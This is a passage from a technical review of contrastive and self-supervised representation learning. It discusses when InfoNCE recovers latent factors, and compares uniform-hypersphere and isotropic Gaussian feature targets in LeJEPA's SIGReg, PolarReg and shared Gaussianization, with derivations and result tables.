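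Rusak and colleagues conclude that real augmentations don't follow even their more general model. On handwritten digits, the factors of augmented partners sometimes formed two clusters instead of one bell shape. The conflict between recovery and accuracy disappeared on Causal3DIdent when they used only one kind of augmentation, but that isn't practical for photographs, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.9% to 48.6% with colour changes alone.

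The table's figures come from the layer before the projection head. On ImageNet, a linear classifier using InfoNCE's features from this layer was 98.7% accurate at telling whether a picture had been turned grey, but only 58.6% accurate using the features after the head. Most of the loss of this information therefore happens in the head. Both theories describe the outputs after the head, but people use the features from before it, which limits what either theory implies about those features.

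### Factors that never change

Latent recovery faces a more basic problem if some factors never change between an anchor and its partner. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) give a diversity condition, which requires that any range of factor values that occurs in the data also be possible for the partner of almost every anchor. The von Mises–Fisher distribution satisfies this condition because it gives every region of the sphere some probability. Ordinary augmentations do not, since no crop or colour change turns a dog into a car. The condition fails whenever the data have any content in von Kügelgen and colleagues' sense.

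Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that when some factors stay fixed, recovering the factors no longer minimises the limiting loss. They divide z into a fixed part u and a varying part v, and compare exact recovery with an encoder that shrinks the varying part:

$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\lVert(u,\lambda v)\rVert},\qquad \lambda<1$$

Suppose u is 0.6, and v is (0.8, 0) for the anchor and (0, 0.8) for its partner. The similarity between anchor and partner is 0.36. With λ = 0.9, it rises to 0.41, because the part on which they agree now counts for more. Shrinking v also makes the features less uniform. But near the uniform distribution, a small distortion of size δ raises the crowding term in proportion to δ², while it improves alignment in proportion to δ. A small enough distortion therefore always lowers the loss.

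They tested this with three-dimensional factors on an ordinary sphere and five generators, using a temperature of 0.3 and batches of 2,000. One encoder was a general-purpose multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers. The other was designed to undo the particular generator. R² again measures how well a linear map from the features predicts the factors.

| Generator | MLP, all factors vary | MLP, one factor fixed | Designed encoder, one factor fixed |
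|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the factors | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Random reversible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | – |
| Rotates slices of the sphere separately | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Twists the sphere into a spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With one factor fixed, the MLP did badly even when the generator just copied the factors and the encoder could have recovered them by copying its input. Yet the MLP's loss was lower than the designed encoder's, at 5.71 compared with 6.06. As in the hypercube example, the less flexible encoder had a higher loss but better features.

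At this temperature and batch size, perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform features on an ordinary sphere would have a loss of about 5.71. The MLP's loss was very close to this, so its features were almost perfectly aligned and uniform, even though they had almost no linear relation to the factors.

The network could do this by mapping the single fixed factor to a long curve that winds around the sphere and covers it almost evenly. Both members of a positive pair share that factor, so they land on the same point. The features would still determine the fixed factor, as the theory of content and style predicts, but a linear map could not recover it. If it could, R² would be at least 0.33, because the fixed factor accounts for a third of the total variance.

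Whether any factors are fixed matters more than how many. With ten factors and a linear generator, R² fell from 0.97 to 0.02 when one factor was fixed. It was 0.30 with nine fixed and 0.03 with all ten fixed. When all ten are fixed, both members of each pair are identical, so alignment is automatic and minimizing the loss only spreads the points out.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also tested a corrected loss that draws negatives only from items with the same fixed factors as the anchor. They prove that exact recovery minimises this loss, but so do other solutions. For the MLP, R² rose to between 0.60 and 0.65 on four of the five generators and fell from 0.72 to 0.62 on the spiral. The network may now be losing the fixed factor, since encoding it does not lower the loss when all negatives share it. All five scores are below 0.67, the maximum for an encoder that loses only that factor. In a separate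 set of runs, the correction also lowered the designed encoders' R² to between 0.57 and 0.71. The fixed factors of real images are unknown, so the negatives would have to be other views of the anchor's own image, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the loss mainly as a theoretical tool.

Recovering the factors with the ordinary InfoNCE loss requires them to change by similar amounts, in addition to meeting the diversity condition. In Rusak and colleagues' artificial data, every factor could change, but InfoNCE still lost the ones that changed most.

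In a test on photographs, Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP on CIFAR-10, each with about 11 million parameters. They trained each network with a full set of augmentations, with cropping alone, and with everything except cropping. The ResNet had the highest linear-probe accuracy with every set, followed by the transformer and then the MLP. The full set gave the best results, although for the MLP it was hardly better than cropping alone. The gap between the ResNet and the MLP was moderate with the full set and much wider without cropping, which fits the idea that architecture matters more when augmentations vary fewer factors.

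But accuracy does not measure recovery, as Zaliaduonis and colleagues acknowledge. On the same dataset, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the style but classified less accurately. A simpler explanation for the results is that two uncropped views share nearly all of their layout, which a flexible network can use as a shortcut. This explanation also fits Saunshi and colleagues' tests without cropping.

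## Whether a uniform or Gaussian distribution is the right target

In high dimensions, spreading features evenly over a hypersphere is nearly the same goal as giving them an isotropic Gaussian distribution. The two targets differ only in the lengths of the feature vectors. Experiments from 2026 suggest that spreading the directions helps, but that requiring an exact Gaussian is stricter than necessary.

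### How the two targets are related

Any feature vector z can be written as a length ρ times a direction u. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, state the exact relation. The vector z follows a Gaussian with variance one in each of d directions if and only if:

- u is uniform on the hypersphere,
- ρ follows the chi distribution, which is the distribution of the square root of a sum of d squared standard normal variables, and
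- ρ and u are independent.

Vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian in 128 dimensions have an average length of 11.3, with a standard deviation of 0.7. They therefore lie in a thin shell, and dividing each by its length barely changes their arrangement.

When a point is drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere, each of its coordinates also has a nearly Gaussian distribution. On an ordinary sphere, a coordinate is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, but its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the number of dimensions grows. Its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 1.8 on the ordinary sphere and 2.95 in 128 dimensions, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

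Like the uniform distribution, the isotropic Gaussian maximises entropy, but under a looser constraint that fixes only the average squared length. *Inference via Interpolation* (2024) proves this well-known result.

### When contrastive features look Gaussian

The InfoNCE loss contains no Gaussian target, but individual coordinates of the features learned with it often look Gaussian. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) gives two sets of conditions under which this must happen as the number of dimensions grows.

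In the first set of assumptions, alignment stops improving at some fixed level. That leaves only the crowding term, which the uniform distribution minimises. If a point is drawn uniformly from the sphere, any fixed number of its coordinates, once rescaled, approach a Gaussian as the dimension grows. To extend the result to features before normalisation, Betser and colleagues also assume that their lengths concentrate around one value. Fixing the level of alignment is a strong assumption because it rules out a less uniform arrangement that is better aligned.

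The second set replaces it with a bound on alignment. For unit-length features with mean μ, the average similarity of a positive pair satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right]\le\eta^2+(1-\eta^2)\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

Here η² is the largest share of the variance in any function of a view that the original image can explain, so it is higher when augmentations are milder. Betser and colleagues assume that uniform features, whose mean is zero, can reach the limit η². They then add a small penalty that favours high entropy and short vectors, and prove that the Gaussian is optimal. The penalty can shrink to zero as the number of dimensions increases. But the Gaussian distribution of lengths comes entirely from this penalty, because InfoNCE does not depend on length.

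The bound also barely restricts alignment for ordinary photographs. Saunshi and colleagues' identification test implies that η² is at least about 0.99 for CIFAR-10 images, so the bound permits almost perfect alignment.

Betser and colleagues ran two standard normality tests on trained networks, one coordinate at a time. The table gives the share of coordinates that passed.

| Features | Anderson–Darling test | D'Agostino–Pearson test |
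|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, contrastive | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, supervised | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| CLIP, image encoder | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| DINO | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| DenseNet, supervised | 42.2% | 49.3% |
| ResNet-34, supervised | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the training objective matters, since the networks had the same architecture and starting weights. The comparison of pretrained models is weaker evidence because the usual output features of a ResNet-34 or DenseNet are averages of non-negative activations, which cannot follow a Gaussian centred on zero whatever the training objective. DINO's Gaussian coordinates are surprising, because it learns by matching the output of a slowly changing copy of itself and uses no negatives. This shows that Gaussian coordinates are not unique to contrastive learning.

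Features can pass these tests even if their joint distribution is not Gaussian. A coordinate adds up many influences, so it can look Gaussian even when the features form clusters or have unequal variances in other directions. This matters for Torralba and Weiss's formula for the contrastive loss, which assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian.

### LeJEPA's argument for a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, make the Gaussian an explicit target. Their method trains a network to predict the features of one view from those of others, without negatives, and adds a term that pushes the features towards an isotropic Gaussian. The argument for this target runs as follows:

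1. Nobody knows the later tasks in advance, so features should work well whatever the labels turn out to be.
2. For a linear probe, unequal variances can increase both the bias and the variance of the learned weights.
3. For nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, the isotropic Gaussian gives the lowest bias of any distribution with the same total variance.
4. The isotropic Gaussian therefore minimises the worst-case risk.

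The bias in step 2 comes from penalising the probe for large weights. Suppose the penalty makes the probe lose a share 0.5/(v + 0.5) of any signal in a direction with variance v. If two directions both have variance 1, the probe loses 33% of the signal in each. If their variances are 1.5 and 0.5, it loses 25% in the first and 50% in the second. Equal variances are therefore better for a task that depends on the second direction and worse for one that depends on the first. The Gaussian's advantage thus depends on step 1, because unequal variances would be better on average if useful properties tend to lie in the directions that vary most.

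Balestriero and LeCun compare features that span the same space, so the variance in step 2 doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised least-squares probe. The probe can undo the stretching by adjusting its weights. Unequal variances do make the weights more uncertain in total. Each weight's uncertainty is proportional to 1/v, where v is the variance of its feature, so the total is 2 when both variances are 1 and 2.67 when they are 1.5 and 0.5.

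Step 2 concerns only variances, so even points on the coordinate axes would satisfy it. The Gaussian shape comes from step 3. A nearest-neighbour classifier averages the labels within some radius r. Where the density of features slopes, more of the neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average. For small r, the squared bias is proportional to r⁴ times

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log p(z)\rVert^2$$

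where p is the density of the features. For a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the smallest J.

However, this theorem does not show that a Gaussian is better than a uniform distribution on the hypersphere. It does not cover distributions confined to the sphere, because they have no density in the surrounding space. Along the sphere, the uniform density has zero gradient. The theorem also assumes a small radius, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions. Among a million independent Gaussian vectors in 256 dimensions, a typical pair is 22.6 apart and a typical vector's nearest neighbour is about 18 away, although the standard deviation in each direction is only 1.

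### How SIGReg works

Testing directly whether thousands of 256-dimensional vectors are Gaussian would take a lot of computation. Balestriero and LeCun's method, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), instead projects the features onto random directions and tests each one-dimensional projection. This is sufficient in principle because a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if and only if its projection onto every direction is a standard normal.

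For a batch of B features and a direction a, the test computes

$$T(a)=B\int w(t)\left|\frac1B\sum_{n=1}^{B}e^{it\,a^\top z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2dt$$

The average inside the bars is the empirical characteristic function, which contains all the information about the projected values. The other term is the characteristic function of a standard normal, and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. SIGReg averages T over about 1,000 directions and draws new directions at every training step. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the batch size.

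No finite number of moments determines a distribution, and high moments give unstable gradients, although matching a few moments would be simpler. If the test compared only means and variances, the method would approach VICReg as the number of directions increased.

The full loss is λ times SIGReg plus 1 − λ times the prediction loss. The prediction loss measures the squared distance between each view's features and the average over the image's large crops. Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05. The method doesn't need a slowly changing copy of the network or the other devices that similar methods use to avoid collapse.

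A large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. Without changes to the method, about 50 architectures from eight families scored between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class subset. The training loss also predicted accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across training settings. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4 raised this to nearly 0.99.

LeJEPA's results against I-JEPA, an earlier method of the same family, are more mixed than Balestriero and LeCun suggest when they say it "consistently" outperforms I-JEPA. When all the labels were used, LeJEPA averaged 79.5% across eight other datasets and I-JEPA averaged 78.5%, although I-JEPA's network was twice as large and trained for three times as many epochs. With one labelled example per class, I-JEPA was slightly ahead, at 30.2% against 29.6%. An improved version of I-JEPA beat both methods in each case. The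 methods differ in more than their target distribution, so these results don't show that the Gaussian shape is responsible for the differences in performance.

### Whether SIGReg reaches its target

Das and Chaudhari first object that SIGReg accepts features that are far from an isotropic Gaussian. They confined batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions to a random subspace and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every batch in a 48-dimensional subspace and 90% of those in a 32-dimensional one.

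The reason is sampling noise. If the features spread evenly over r of d dimensions, with the total variance kept at d, their variance along a random direction differs from 1 by a typical amount of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}}$$

For r = 48 and d = 64, this is 0.10. In a batch of 256 vectors from a true Gaussian, the measured variance along any direction is typically off by 0.09, so the two cases look alike. Testing more directions does not change either number. A batch of 1,024 lowers the noise to 0.04, and SIGReg can then detect the missing dimensions.

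Those batches were constructed to pass the test, but trained encoders had a similar problem. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions that equals d when all variances are equal. For an encoder with 64 outputs trained on small photographs, the ratio was 22.6 at epoch 40 and 40.0 at epoch 200. A sample of true Gaussian vectors as large as their validation set would have a ratio of nearly 64.

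### Why length should depend on direction

Their second objection is that alignment conflicts with the Gaussian target. If all views of image i have length ρᵢ, the alignment term is proportional to

$$\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$$

where Dᵢ measures how much the directions of the image's views disagree. Suppose a clear photograph has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.4, and the available lengths are 15 and 17. The sum is 118.9 if the ambiguous photograph gets the shorter vector and 138.1 if it gets the longer one. Exchanging the lengths leaves their overall distribution unchanged, so the network can improve alignment by giving ambiguous images shorter vectors.

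Ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, while clear ones lie near the centre of a class. An embedding's length therefore depends on its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari found this dependence in encoders trained with SIGReg as well as in their own.

They then replaced SIGReg with separate terms for the three conditions. One compares the sorted lengths of the feature vectors in a batch with the quantiles of the chi distribution. Another compares the sorted dot products between images' directions with the quantiles expected if the directions were uniform on the hypersphere. An optional third term penalises dependence between length and direction. PolarReg, their final method, drops the third term and uses the other two to set a target position for each feature vector, so their weights don't need retuning for each dataset.

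The table gives linear-probe results on ImageNet-100. Higher numbers in the last column mean stronger dependence.

| Regulariser | Accuracy | Dependence of length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence terms | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction terms only | 81.00% | 114.7 |
| PolarReg | 82.42% | – |

The first three rows show the gain from addressing each objection separately. Enforcing the full Gaussian target more effectively added about one point, and relaxing the independence condition added another.

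With a large vision transformer (ViT-L) trained on full ImageNet, PolarReg reached the final accuracy of VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA, in 86 epochs instead of 400.

| Method | Network | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | ViT-L | 100 | 75.6% |
| VISReg | ViT-L | 100 | 75.6% |
| VISReg | ViT-L | 400 | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | ViT-L | 100 | 77.2% |
| PolarReg | ViT-L | 400 | 78.8% |
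| PolarReg | ViT-B | 400 | 76.7% |
| DINO | ViT-B | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | ViT-B | 400 | 79.8% |

The table has no 400-epoch run of LeJEPA, so it shows the saving only against VISReg. DINO and iBOT, which have no explicit Gaussian target, did even better with the smaller network. Enforcing the target better improves this family of methods, but it isn't necessary for high accuracy.

Das and Chaudhari's method, PolarReg, is also less radical than their paper's title suggests, because it still pushes directions towards the uniform distribution. If it fully succeeds in 256 dimensions, the average squared feature along every direction lies within 12.5% of 1. Their encoders with separate length and direction terms also had higher participation ratios than those trained with SIGReg. These experiments support letting length vary with direction, but they do not support the argument, which Das and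 Chaudhari cite, that natural tasks may suit unequal variances.

Feature length is a useful measure of confidence, but normalising the features discards it. When Das and Chaudhari kept only the 10% of ImageNet validation images with the longest features, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 91.8%.

In these experiments, the regularisers act on the output of a projection head, while the probes use features from earlier layers. Balestriero and LeCun's argument is about the features the probe receives, so it does not directly explain the gains.

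### Clusters or an even spread

If the later task is classification, one might prefer each class to form a tight cluster, as supervised training encourages. A uniform or isotropic Gaussian distribution limits how tight the clusters can be, because its variance is the same in every direction and the means of K classes vary in at most K − 1 directions. Differences between class means can therefore account for at most (K − 1)/d of the total variance in d dimensions, or about 7% for ten classes in 128 dimensions.

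This limit hardly affects a linear probe with plenty of labels, which can use the nine directions that separate the classes and ignore the other 119. It matters more for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses all 128. Suppose the nine directions separate the classes perfectly and the rest are Gaussian noise. The average squared distance is 238 between images of the same class and 258 between images of different classes, and individual distances vary by chance by more than this gap. With ten labelled images per class, the nearest one would have the right class a little under half the time. If class differences made up half of the total variance instead, the nearest image would almost always have the right class.

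Wang and Liu's temperature experiments fit this argument, since their most uniform features were not the most accurate. Betser and colleagues found that supervised features were far from Gaussian. This shows that training with labels makes features less evenly spread, but not that an even spread reduces accuracy.

With many classes, the conflict largely disappears. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so in 256 dimensions the limit (K − 1)/d is above 1 and has no effect. The classes can form clusters whose centres are spread evenly. Betser and colleagues also say that classes can stay well separated while the overall distribution is approximately Gaussian. In one of their experiments, the inputs formed 25 clusters, and every coordinate of the learned features still passed both tests of normality. An even spread therefore does the most harm when there are few classes, many dimensions and few labels.

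### Testing alignment and spread together

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a single Gaussian test could replace both the alignment and uniformity parts of the contrastive loss. Their method, shared Gaussianization, averages the unit-length features of two views, multiplies the average by a random length from the chi distribution, and uses SIGReg's test to compare the result with an isotropic Gaussian. The result is exactly Gaussian if the views agree and their directions are uniform. Disagreement between the views shortens their average, which reduces the variance. For example, if two views have a cosine of 0.9, the squared length of their average is 0.95, so the variance is 5% too small.

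The shared Gaussianization loss has the same ideal solution as InfoNCE, but away from that solution the two losses can rank features differently because they penalize misalignment differently. Shared Gaussianization barely penalizes small disagreements between views. With τ = 0.2 and uniform features, a cosine of 0.9 between views adds 0.5 to the InfoNCE loss but only about 0.0001 to the shared Gaussianization loss. Halving a small misalignment halves the InfoNCE penalty but cuts the shared Gaussianization penalty to a quarter.

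This can reward an encoder for representing irrelevant detail. Suppose an encoder's features leave gaps on the hypersphere. If each view's random tint shifts its features slightly, the shifts blur the distribution and partly fill the gaps. Zhao and colleagues prove that a small amount of such random variation always lowers the shared Gaussianization loss when features are aligned but not uniform. When features are nearly uniform, the variation raises the InfoNCE loss.

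They tested this on the artificial content-and-style data described earlier. They used a probe to measure how much of the style the features predicted beyond what the content predicted, expressed as an R² on new data.

| Training | R² for style |
|---|---|
| InfoNCE | −0.02 |
| Shared Gaussianization | 0.11 |
| Shared Gaussianization with an alignment penalty | −0.02 |
| InfoNCE, then shared Gaussianization | 0.14 |
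| InfoNCE, then shared Gaussianization with the penalty | −0.02 |

The last two rows start from the same half-trained InfoNCE encoders, whose R² was 0.03. Switching them to shared Gaussianization made them retain more style and brought the shared Gaussianization loss below its value for fully trained InfoNCE encoders. The encoders therefore retain style because doing so lowers the loss, not because training failed to minimise it.

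An explicit penalty on misalignment removes style if encoding it adds more to the penalty than it gains in uniformity. The same rule applies to LeJEPA, where a larger λ puts less weight on misalignment relative to spread. Across 34 LeJEPA encoders, the rule separated those that kept style from those that did not. However, Zhao and colleagues measured the uniformity gains after training, so they have not shown that the rule can predict the outcome before training.

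The threshold also depends on batch size, because LeJEPA's code multiplies the Gaussian test by the number of items in the batch. Encoders began to retain style at a λ between 0.1 and 0.2 with batches of 64, between 0.03 and 0.05 with batches of 256, and between 0.01 and 0.02 with batches of 1,024. Encoders trained with LeJEPA's recommended λ of 0.05 would therefore retain style in this test at the two larger batch sizes. The thresholds for photographs may be quite different, and Zhao and colleagues list natural images as a next step.

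With a smaller λ of 0.01 and a batch size of 256, LeJEPA discarded the style, but its uniformity excess was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for InfoNCE.

### Spreading terms in widely used models

Some widely used models encourage spread without aiming for a full Gaussian. DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025, includes a term called KoLeo in its training loss:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\min_{j\ne i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert$$

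The KoLeo regularizer pushes each image's feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in a group of images. Halving every nearest-neighbour distance raises the loss by 0.69, however far apart the features were, so the regularizer is very sensitive to near-duplicates and tight clumps.

Google trained EmbeddingGemma, a text model released in the same year, with a penalty on the average squared dot product between the embeddings of different texts. For vectors of length one in m dimensions, this average is lowest, at 1/m, when the embeddings' average squared component is the same in every direction. The penalty therefore discourages dimensional collapse, but four evenly spaced points on a circle minimise it just as well as a uniform distribution over the whole circle.
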